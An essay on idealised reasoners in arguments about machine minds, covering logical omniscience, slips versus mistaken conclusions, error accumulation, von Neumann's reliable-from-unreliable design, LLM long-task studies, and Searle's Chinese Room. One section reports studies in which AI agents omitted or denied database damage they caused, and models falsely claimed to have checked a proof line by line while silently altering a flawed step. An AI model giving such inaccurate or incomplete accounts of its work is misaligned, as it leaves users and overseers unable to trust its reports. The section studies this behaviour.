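# Idealised reasoners in thought experiments about machine minds

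## What it means to idealise a reasoner

An idealised reasoner is an imagined reasoner stipulated to lack some limit that real reasoners have. It might never forget anything, never make a mistake in following a rule, or believe everything that follows from what it already believes. Logicians and economists routinely use such reasoners, and philosophers often rely on them when arguing about whether a machine could have a mind. John Searle, for example, imagined a man who memorises a whole rulebook for answering questions in Chinese, and held that the man would still understand no Chinese. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that, for any consistent machine, a human mathematician can see some mathematical truth that the machine cannot prove. No real person could learn Searle's rulebook, and real mathematicians make mistakes. These limits defeat some arguments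 but not others, so one has to check what the idealisation contributes in each case.

### Counting marbles

Suppose someone gives a robot a bowl of marbles and asks how many there are. The robot counts them and reports 40. For that report to be reliable, the robot has to remember which marbles it has already counted, or it will count some twice. It has to tell the marbles apart, since two red ones that touch can look like one, and one that rolls across the bowl can look like a new one. It has to give each marble one number and skip no numbers. It also has to infer the total correctly from the last number. If it numbers the marbles from 0, as many computer programs do, it will finish on 39 and report 39 unless it adds one.

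The case involves four independent assumptions: perfect memory, correct identification, freedom from error in carrying out a rule, and correct deduction. A robot with perfect memory will still miscount if its camera merges two marbles, because it will accurately remember counting one. A correct total does not show that all four assumptions held, since a robot that misses one marble and counts another twice will still report 40.

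People have the same difficulties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items, later work suggesting as few as four, and evidence that the visual system can follow only about four moving objects at a time. A person counting loose marbles gets round these limits by moving each counted marble into a second bowl. They then don't have to remember which marbles they have counted or tell one marble from another.

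### Terms from logic and computing

*Competence* is what a system can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does on a particular occasion, given its limits and any disturbances. Noam Chomsky made the distinction standard in linguistics in the 1960s. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication has the competence to multiply any two numbers, but may still get a sum wrong when tired. Many idealised reasoners are described by their competence alone, with the limits on performance removed.

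A set of statements is *consistent* if no contradiction follows from it, and *sound* if all the statements in it are true. If the bowl holds 41 marbles and a robot's only belief about the bowl is that it holds 40, the robot's beliefs about the bowl are consistent but not sound. Soundness guarantees consistency, because truths cannot contradict one another. Consistency does not guarantee soundness, which matters a good deal in the Gödelian arguments.

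A *formal system* consists of a precisely specified language, starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules depend only on the written form of the statements, so a clerk who didn't understand them could still check a derivation line by line.

A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imagined device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. Most logicians accept that it can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules with unlimited paper and time. For every formal system there is a Turing machine that prints out the system's theorems one after another, so results about formal systems bear on machines. The Turing machine is also an idealisation, because no real computer has an endless tape or is wholly free of hardware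 faults.

### Logical omniscience

*Logical omniscience*, the idealisation that logicians have studied most closely, means believing every logical consequence of what one believes. The idea comes from epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* is the field's founding text, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*.

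Hintikka started from the possibilities that a person cannot rule out. Someone in a windowless room does not know whether it is raining, so for all that person knows the world could be a rainy one or a dry one. A look outside eliminates one of the two. Knowing something, on this picture, means that it is true in every possible world still left open. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, sets out the rule in roughly this form, where $K_a p$ means that agent $a$ knows that $p$:

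$$K_a p \text{ is true at world } w \iff p \text{ is true at every world that } a \text{ cannot rule out at } w$$

If an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world its knowledge leaves open, then it is logically omniscient. Suppose the agent knows $p$, and $p$ logically implies $q$. Then $p$ is true in all of those worlds, and because possible worlds are logically coherent, so is $q$. The agent therefore knows $q$, however long the proof from $p$ to $q$ is. Logical truths hold in every world, so every agent knows all of them without any reasoning. The same thing happens if we replace knowledge with belief, or if we use the Bayesian approach, which represents a reasoner by the probabilities it assigns to statements, because the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1.

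No finite reasoner is like this. There are infinitely many logical truths, and Dantas points out in *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief* that a reasoner with a finite memory cannot store infinitely many beliefs or carry out infinitely many steps of inference in a finite time. Much smaller tasks are also out of reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which someone wants to check just 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. A truth table for 140 statements has 2<sup>140</sup> lines, about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, and even an extremely fast supercomputer would need some 20 billion years to get through it.

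In 1962 Hintikka defended the assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know by arguing that the logic describes which positions a person can defend. Suppose somebody claims to know $p$ but not whether $q$, and another person shows, by an argument the first would accept, that $q$ follows from $p$. It would then be irrational for the first person to keep professing ignorance of $q$. Jago argues persuasively that this defence fails. Some proofs are too long for any physical being to take in, so some consequences have no argument that a person could accept. One could require only that a proof exist, but then the defence amounts to saying that $q$ follows from $p$ because it follows from $p$, which gives no reason to call the result knowledge. By 1975 Hintikka had changed his approach and allowed worlds that look possible to the agent but contain a hidden contradiction.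 For instance, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could not rule out a world in which it was false.

A more modest justification is easier to defend. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, treats logical omniscience as a side effect of a convenient way of representing beliefs. It does no harm as long as nobody uses the model to study how people make deductions, the one thing it gets badly wrong. One can also read the model as describing what an agent's information implies, whether or not the agent has worked it out, which is enough for many purposes in computer science.

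Less idealised models exist, but they have drawbacks. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, compares four ways of building them. One simply lists what the agent knows, and another counts an agent as knowing something only if the agent's own algorithm returns "yes" when queried. Solaki, Berto and Smets, in *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, describe agents who use up cognitive resources with each inference and have to stop when these run out. How far to reduce the idealisation is a matter of judgement. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) presents the whole problem as balancing the degree of idealisation against the abilities of the agents being modelled.

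### Simplifications, standards and premises

The same ideal can serve different purposes, and often it serves as a simplification. Physicists study motion on a frictionless plane without supposing that such planes exist, and an economist may assume perfectly logical buyers because this makes the mathematics tractable and the predictions are close enough. Roussos distinguishes simplifications that distort a feature of the real thing, such as setting friction to zero, from those that leave out irrelevant features. Anyone using such a model needs to know which of its results apply to the real world. In *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, Yap interprets epistemic logic as a description that idealises its subject much as a scientific model does.

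An ideal can also set a standard. On this view, nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, but people reason better the closer they come to doing so. However, Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many supposed norms of rationality are simplifying assumptions that theorists adopted for convenience. The best method for an unlimited reasoner can also be a terrible one for a limited reasoner. In an example from Dantas, a reasoner that makes inferences instantaneously can solve any problem whose answers it can check, by guessing at random and checking each guess. This method is as good as any other for that reasoner, but a human who used it would hardly ever solve anything. Such concerns have led some philosophers to propose standards that finite reasoners can meet, such as Cherniak's "minimal rationality", which requires a reasoner to remove only some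 of its inconsistencies.

An ideal can serve as a premise in an argument about what minds are. Reason (2016), in *Consciousness is not a physically provable property*, argues that no computing machine or other physical system can be certain that it is conscious. The argument assumes a machine with the deductive powers of a human being and no systematic bias against reasoning logically. Such a machine could work out that any process it used to check its own consciousness might be faulty, as might any check on that process. The argument takes human beings to be certain that they are conscious, so Reason concludes that human minds are not wholly physical. This applies only to absolute certainty. Reason (2017), in *A Theoretical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem*, states that the proof does not stop a physical system from being *reasonably* certain that it is conscious.

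An ideal needs the most care when it serves as a premise in an argument about what humans or machines are. Such an argument establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true of actual humans or machines, or if someone can show that the differences between them and the ideal don't undermine the conclusion. Usually no experiment would reveal that they do. When an ideal is instead a simplification in a model, and it is too crude, the model's predictions go wrong and someone eventually notices. When it is a standard, it may still be sound even if a reasoner falls short of it.

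Idealisation can also mislead when an argument compares two kinds of reasoner, as most arguments about machine minds do. If only one is idealised, the difference between them may come entirely from that stipulation. In Reason's argument, humans are certain that they are conscious, beyond any possibility of error. If people are in fact only extremely confident of this, the proof does not distinguish them from a physical system, which may also be extremely confident.

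### Replacing the ideal with something close to it

One can test for this by replacing the ideal reasoner with a near-ideal one, which has only a small, stated rate or amount of error, and seeing whether the conclusion stands, weakens or fails. Scientists do something similar when they add a little friction to a model that assumes none and check whether the results change much. Roussos recommends the practice to philosophers but expects it to be harder for them, since their assumptions rarely include a number they could adjust. Whoever applies the test therefore has to specify how often the reasoner errs, in what way, and whether it notices.

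Small departures from an idealising assumption can matter a great deal. Roussos cites an example from voting theory, where majorities choosing among three or more options can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. William Gehrlein's 1983 simulations showed that these cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, which caused some alarm about whether democracy was rational. But the simulations assumed that each voter was equally likely to hold any possible ranking of the options. Christian List later proved that with suitable departures from that assumption, however slight, the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the electorate grows.

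To apply the test to the marbles, suppose the robot has one chance in a thousand of making an error at each marble, and that the errors are independent. It then counts a bowl of 40 without an error about 96 percent of the time. The claim that there are roughly 40 marbles stands. The claim that there are exactly 40 weakens from certain to very probable. The claim that the robot could not possibly be wrong fails, as it would at any error rate above zero. The length of the task also matters, since the same robot would count 1,000 marbles without an error only about 37 percent of the time.

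## Freedom from error: slips, mistaken conclusions and errors that go unnoticed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) distinguished between failing to carry out a rule and reaching a false conclusion despite carrying it out correctly. A robot that makes an error at one marble in a thousand sometimes fails in the first way. A robot that numbers 40 marbles from 0 and reports the last number as the total makes the second kind of error, because it follows its counting rule perfectly but reports 39. Someone who treats the two kinds of error as one can credit a machine with much more than its design guarantees.

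### Turing's two kinds of mistake

Turing's article proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. He may have had this in mind when he wrote an example in which the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low, 105621.

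Turing then argued that the objection confuses two kinds of error. An *error of functioning*, or slip, happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An *error of conclusion*, or mistaken conclusion, happens when the machine types a false statement. Errors of conclusion can arise only once somebody attaches a meaning to the output, and they don't require a fault. A machine that repeatedly prints "0 = 1" may be working perfectly. So may a machine that generalises from the evidence it has met, although this method is bound to produce false conclusions occasionally. Turing gives the example of English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English.

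Philosophers usually prefer to ignore slips, and Turing pointed out that they are then discussing "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions. An abstract machine cannot slip, by definition, because its table of instructions determines what it does next, and a machine that did anything else would be a different machine. This definition does not rule out mistaken conclusions, so a machine can follow its program perfectly and still make false statements. The Gödelian arguments need mathematicians who reach no false conclusions, which is a much stronger requirement than freedom from slips.

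Describing a machine as digital is a further idealisation. Turing noted that everything moves continuously, so strictly speaking no machine jumps from one definite state to another. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but we ignore them because the two resting positions are so far apart. In most physical systems a tiny disturbance can grow, and Turing suggested that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The idealisation does little harm because small disturbances in a digital machine usually die away, since a switch that is nearly on still counts as on. Only a disturbance large enough to flip the switch causes a slip.

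### Kripke on what counts as a malfunction

Calling something a slip assumes there is a rule that the machine was supposed to follow. Saul Kripke argued that nothing in the machine's physical behaviour settles which rule that is. He made the argument in a long footnote to his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* and in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets it out from a transcript of one of the lectures.

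Kripke argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the state it is, regardless of what the thing in that state is made of. In Hilary Putnam's 1967 version, mental processes are steps in a program that the brain runs. When someone works out 13 × 14 in their head and says "182", the functionalist holds that their brain has run a multiplication routine. Kripke asks what makes it a routine for multiplying.

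The brain cannot give the product of every pair of numbers, because it has limited storage and, like every physical device, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down for good. Burgess illustrates the difficulty with an invented operation called "nultiplication". It gives the same results as multiplication for numbers below some enormous number *N*, larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, and gives 0 for anything else. Nobody will ever meet a case where the two operations differ, so everything a person or a calculator has ever done fits both equally well.

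The natural reply, that the brain *would* give the right product if it had enough memory and never malfunctioned, assumes that we already know which outputs would be malfunctions. If the device is a nultiplier, 0 is the right output for two gigantic numbers. An object therefore malfunctions relative to a program, while physics describes only what the object does.

Whether a machine has made an error can depend on which program we judge it by. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The chip used a built-in table to divide, and five entries were missing from the table. It perfectly followed the rule built into its circuits, but that was not the rule its designers intended, and by their rule every chip of that design malfunctioned.

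The designers' intentions determine what a computer chip is for, but brains have no human designer. Burgess denies that evolution can take the designer's place, because natural selection explains why animals with efficient hearts survive but does not give the heart a purpose. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers hold that an organ's evolutionary history does determine what the organ is for.

Functionalists have other replies. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler defends the usual explanation of how a physical object can compute something and argues that it can meet Kripke's criticisms without circularity. One could pursue this line by describing a device's normal working conditions in purely physical terms. For a calculator, these might be an intact circuit, a steady voltage and a moderate temperature. A slip is then a departure from what the device does under those conditions,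 so nobody has to decide beforehand which answers are right. Kripke could still ask why those conditions count as normal, and what fixes the calculator's answer for numbers too large for it to hold.

Burgess raises a different reply, which draws on David Lewis's work. Perhaps some functions are more natural than others, independently of human interests, and a device computes the most natural function that its behaviour approximates. The device would then be computing multiplication rather than nultiplication. Burgess finds this hard to believe but does not refute it. He also doubts that Kripke's argument applies to the kind of functionalism that defines mental states by their causes and effects without mentioning programs.

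Measuring error rates still makes sense despite Kripke's argument. An answer of 183 to 13 × 14 is wrong whether the task was to multiply or to "nultiply", which gives the same result in this case. Once people have agreed on a task, they can count slips in any run short enough to carry out. But anyone who idealises the reasoner by removing every limit on its memory and lifespan has to choose which of many functions the unlimited reasoner would compute, because the limited reasoner's behaviour does not determine which one it is.

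### How errors add up

Suppose a reasoner has a probability *e* of a slip at each step of a task, that slips are independent of one another, and that a single slip spoils the result. The chance of completing *n* steps without a slip is

$$P(\text{no slip in } n \text{ steps}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, this comes to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a reasoner can complete with a given probability *s*:

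$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

A reasoner that slips on 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a slip. If it slips on 0.1 percent, that rises to about 693 steps. The two reasoners would score almost the same on a test of single steps, at 99 and 99.9 percent.

Now suppose that the reasoner checks its work. Its checks catch a share *c* of its errors, and it repairs every error it catches. The rate of unnoticed errors is then *e*(1 − *c*) per step, and the chance of finishing without one is

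$$P(\text{no unnoticed error}) = \bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

A reasoner that slips at 1 percent of steps has a 37 percent chance of reaching a correct result after 100 steps. Checks that catch 90 percent of its errors raise that chance to 90 percent, the same effect as cutting the error rate by a factor of ten. If the task is ten times as long, the chance falls back to 37 percent even with the checks.

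| Steps | No checks | Checks catch 90% of errors | Checks catch 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

These figures are optimistic in some ways. They are calculated as if repairs never introduced new errors, checks never led the reasoner to change a correct step, and errors were independent. Repeating a check helps only if the second check can catch errors that the first one missed, but someone who misreads a word because they know what it ought to be will probably misread it again.

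An unnoticed error is also hard to count, since the reasoner's own checks don't reveal it. In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya described a way to estimate the number with two proofreaders. Suppose one finds 30 misprints, the other finds 24, and 20 appear on both lists. The second proofreader found 20 of the first one's 30, or two thirds, so the 24 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 36. Together the proofreaders found 34, which leaves about two that neither noticed. The estimate depends on the proofreaders working independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of misprint, it will be too low.

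The formula never gives a probability of exactly 1, however many imperfect checks a reasoner adds. This matters little in engineering, but it bears on whether a reasoner could certify itself beyond any possible error.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann tackled the same problem for hardware in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, which he published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Computers then ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. Von Neumann treated error as an essential part of how a machine works and asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each fail with some fixed probability.

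His basic method is to run three copies of a machine on the same input and take the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability *e*, independently of the others, then the chance that exactly two err is 3*e*²(1 − *e*) and the chance that all three err is *e*³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

If each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, the vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time. Voting reduces errors when each copy's error rate is below 50 percent, makes no difference at 50 percent, and increases errors above that.

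The device that counts the votes can fail as well. If it gives the wrong output with probability *ε*, the overall error rate becomes

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3e^2-2e^3),$$

which can never be lower than *ε*. Extra copies do not help, since the last component always has the final say. When von Neumann considered long chains of such votes, he found that a component error rate of one sixth or more drives the output towards a 50 percent chance of being wrong, at which point it carries no information. At a component error rate of 8 percent, the output settles at an error rate of about 10 percent. His full proof, which covers any network, needs components that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. It is also wildly expensive, because each additional layer of the network triples the number of parts. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10<sup>76</sup> of them.

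To make a machine more reliable than its last component, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, a technique he called multiplexing. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93 percent of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7 percent are. Anything in between is a malfunction. No single component can then spoil the output, and extra components push each bundle back towards all or none of its wires being active. With components that fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7 percent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in about 1.6 in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires in place of each one to run for eight hours between errors. This was impractical in 1952, though he thought such numbers might be reasonable for the tiny components of a brain.

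All of these results assume that components fail independently, which von Neumann admitted was unrealistic. A fault that affects every copy at once puts another lower limit on the error rate. If there is a 0.1 percent chance of such a fault, the majority will be wrong at least 0.1 percent of the time, however good the copies otherwise are. Voting can therefore correct slips but not a mistaken conclusion that comes from the program itself. Three robots that all number their marbles from 0 will vote unanimously for 39, and three of the faulty Pentiums would have given the same wrong quotient.

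Errors can also become linked over time if a component's output feeds back into its own input, because one error can then lead to the next. Von Neumann's remedy was to shuffle the wires in each bundle so that an error did not keep returning to the component that made it.

### Tests of long error-free execution

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be used to test how well the arithmetic fits a real reasoner. They learn to predict text, and nothing in their construction guarantees that they will carry out a rule the same way every time. Sinha and colleagues tested how many simple steps such a model can carry out in a row. So that the model only had to carry out a plan, not devise one, they gave it a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. They then gave it one word per turn, and it had to look up the word's number and add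 it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result, far higher than the rate on the first step, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

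To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier answers that the model could see. With a fully correct record, large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the less accurate the model became. A model that predicts likely text will tend to follow a series of wrong answers with another wrong answer, much like von Neumann's machine with feedback. These models' errors are therefore not independent, and (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, with *e* taken from the first step, greatly overestimates their chance of completing *n* steps without error.

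The effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. These models could also process many more words in a single turn. The largest number of words for which a model gave the correct sum at least 80 percent of the time was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If slips are independent and each one makes the total wrong, GPT-5's result implies roughly one slip in 10,000 steps.

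*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied something close to von Neumann's method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other.

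When an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of completing all *n* moves correctly is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^k\right)^{-n}.$$

At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the researchers saw when the model kept its answers short, the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly without voting is about 1 in 10<sup>456</sup>. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9 percent. In the actual run, the system made every move without an error.

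The result depended on keeping errors independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Voting cannot help when a model consistently gets a step wrong. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a single such step makes success practically impossible, even if the model handles the rest of the task well.

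The million moves without an error reflect the reliability of the whole system, so they do not make GPT-4.1 mini an ideal reasoner. The researchers supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the position from one copy of the model to the next. Later work suggests that a single model can do without some of this support. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model works through MD5, a standard way to compute a short fingerprint of a file, in 196 steps, each depending on the one before. Software tools do the arithmetic, while the model has to call them in the right order and copy four numbers exactly from each call to the next. The paper argues that, given the right context, a model can manage such a procedure by itself.

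Results still vary widely between models. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares procedures of 5 and 95 steps. The share of answers that showed the right number of steps was more than 50 percentage points lower on the longer procedures for two of the models, but only 7 points lower for another. Showing the right number of steps was also weak evidence of correct work, because only 36.9 percent of the answers that did so got every step right.

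### Errors that models leave unreported

People often rely on a model's own account of the work it did for them, so an error the model leaves out may go unnoticed. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides* (2026) examines how often this happens when AI agents, models that can act on a computer system, damage a database.

The study covered 739 trials in which the agent did some damage. In 123 of them the agent produced no final report, almost always because it had reached its limit on the number of turns. An automatic checker read the other 616 reports and flagged 49 as omitting or denying the damage. The researchers read those 49 and found that 23 were accurate. One of the 23 named the table that the agent had deleted and added that another table was untouched. That leaves at least 26 misleading reports, about 4 percent of the 616. Together with the trials that had no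 report, at least 149 of the 739, or 20 percent, ended without a usable account of the damage.

The true figures may be higher, because the researchers did not reread the reports that the checker had passed. The study therefore shows that *c* is hard to measure. The checker was wrong about nearly half of the reports it flagged, and people had to recheck those reports to find this out. An unreported error may also have been noticed, and these figures don't distinguish agents that failed to detect the damage from agents that detected it and left it out.

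*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case that looks more like a failure to notice. The researchers asked models to review a mathematical proof in which one step relied on too weak a condition. Some models approved the proof and restated the faulty step with the correct, stronger condition, without mentioning the change. These models also said that they had gone through the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. The paper suggests, as an interpretation, that the models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

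If that is right, the share of errors a check catches depends heavily on the kind of error. A model might catch nearly every arithmetic slip but hardly ever catch a flaw in a proof it has often seen in its correct form. Taking a vote among several copies of the model would not help much, since they would probably all make the same substitution.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a programming agent may complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed or how its solution works. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a system knows what it did.

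### Chips that leave no room for consciousness

Engineers go to great lengths to keep computer chips free of slips. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, argue that this very reliability rules out consciousness in AI systems, provided that consciousness makes a difference to what physical things do. The argument has three premises:

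1. The testing of processors ensures that nothing can change the computation they carry out, because engineers either exclude such effects or suppress them.
2. If consciousness makes a difference to how physical systems behave, and AI systems are conscious, then something does change the computation of an AI system.
3. AI systems run on processors.

It follows that if consciousness makes such a difference, AI systems are not conscious.

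Kleiner and Ludwig call a property *dynamically relevant* if a system with the property behaves differently over time from what a given theory would predict without it. Suppose a theory of moving cars takes no account of luggage or of the colour of the seats. A heavy box in the boot changes how the car corners, so the load is dynamically relevant. The colour of the seats is not. To apply this to consciousness, let $k_P$ be the course of events that a physical theory predicts by itself, and $k_M$ the physical course of events according to a theory that includes consciousness. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if

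$$\text{the system is conscious} \;\Rightarrow\; k_M \neq k_P.$$

Kleiner and Ludwig base their case that consciousness is dynamically relevant on how scientists study it. In a typical experiment, a subject presses a button to indicate whether she consciously saw an image. If her consciousness made no difference to whether she pressed the button, her pressing it would not be evidence about her experience, and neither would anything else she did or said. Kleiner and Ludwig accept that consciousness might make no difference, but argue that a science of consciousness would then make no sense.

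The proof is by contradiction. Suppose consciousness is dynamically relevant and some AI system is conscious. Engineers test a chip's design before manufacture and then test the finished chip, so the chip performs the same computation that physics without consciousness predicts. Kleiner and Ludwig also assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation, not on finer physical details of the chip. A system that behaved exactly as physics without consciousness predicts would perform the same computation, so it would be conscious too. But dynamical relevance means that no conscious system behaves exactly as that physics predicts.

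The second premise is the easiest to doubt. A chess program's evaluation of a position affects which move it plays, yet every transistor works as specified. If consciousness is a process that a program carries out, as many functionalists believe, it can affect what the machine does in the same way. It would also affect which button a human subject presses without any departure from physics. The button experiment therefore supports dynamical relevance only in the weak sense that a person's reports depend on their consciousness. The proof needs the strong sense, in which even the most fundamental physics makes incorrect predictions about conscious systems.

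Kleiner and Ludwig try to prove that relevance "passes downward", meaning that anything that makes a difference relative to a coarse theory also makes one relative to a more fundamental theory. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. Temperature alters the voltage in a circuit in ways that simple circuit theory does not predict, so temperature is dynamically relevant to that theory. A more fundamental physics that already takes account of heat would predict the voltage correctly, so temperature would not be dynamically relevant to it. Consciousness might likewise be relevant to a coarse description of the brain but already included in a complete one. Their argument is much stronger against views on which consciousness adds something to physics, either as a separate substance or as a new power that appears only in complex systems.

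Someone who holds such a view could instead reject the assumption that only the computation matters. Consciousness might slightly alter the currents in a chip without ever flipping a bit, and the usual tests would not rule that out. But such a consciousness could never affect the machine's output.

Kleiner and Ludwig consider several objections, including that testing is imperfect, so real chips are only nearly free of slips. They reply that the effects of consciousness should be systematic, while the errors that testing misses are mostly random and so unlikely to leave enough room for those effects. The reply is plausible. The Pentium's division error was systematic and did get through testing, but the missing entries in its lookup table explain it completely. The argument works nearly as well for a chip that slips once in many billions of operations as for one that never slips.

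Kleiner and Ludwig respond to the objection that a deterministic system could be conscious by saying that their theorem allows for this. The obstacle, according to them, is that engineers have forced the chip to follow a formal theory that takes no account of consciousness. They allow that consciousness could have slightly more influence in machines whose specification includes chance. It could affect which of the permitted outcomes occurred, but not their probabilities, and they doubt that this would be enough. Language models usually don't allow even this influence, although they normally choose their words partly at random, because the random numbers usually come from a deterministic program that runs on the same kind of chip. Quantum computers might allow more influence if consciousness turned out to play a part in quantum measurement.

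According to the theorem, if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems are not conscious. If it is not dynamically relevant, it cannot cause them to say anything. Either way, an AI system that says it is conscious does not say so because it is conscious. This conclusion depends on the second premise. If consciousness is a process in the program, it could be among the causes of the statement.

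The effect of error-tolerant hardware on the argument depends on whether the errors are corrected. In a machine built on von Neumann's plan, components fail all the time, but the machine removes the effects before they reach the output, so the first premise still holds for the computation as a whole. The same is true of computer memory that automatically corrects flipped bits. Some experimental chips instead compute with continuously varying currents, or save energy by leaving small errors uncorrected. Unless such a chip is made to match an exact specification, the first premise fails and the theorem no longer applies. This would not show that the chip was conscious, because ordinary electrical noise would explain its deviations unless someone found a pattern in them that physics could not account for.

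Brains may correct errors too. Von Neumann noted that nerves are bundles of fibres, like the bundles of wires in his design, and suggested that some groups of neurons might restore signals to their proper level. If they do, they would also suppress some of the small deviations through which consciousness could act. Kleiner and Ludwig can answer that nobody designed the brain to follow a theory that leaves consciousness out, so its error correction need not remove the effects of consciousness along with the noise. Supporting that answer would require finding such effects in the brain.

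## Perfect memory: the memorised rulebook and the driver who forgets

A reasoner can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it runs out of room for information or forgets some of it. Philosophers often remove both problems by giving the reasoner a "perfect memory", but unlimited storage and perfect retention are separate assumptions. A reasoner could retain everything it stores and still run out of room, or have unlimited room and still forget. Searle's argument about the memorised rulebook depends mainly on unlimited storage. The effects of forgetting are easier to see in a smaller problem, where a driver has to remember only whether he has already passed an exit.

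### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He had in mind the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger.

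Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back when people pass symbols in, and he can follow them by shape alone. The people outside call the symbols they pass in "questions" and the ones he returns "answers". With good enough rules, nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and according to Searle a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks.

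The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the core of Searle's argument in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. Together, they imply that strong AI is false.

According to a common objection, the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the working in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

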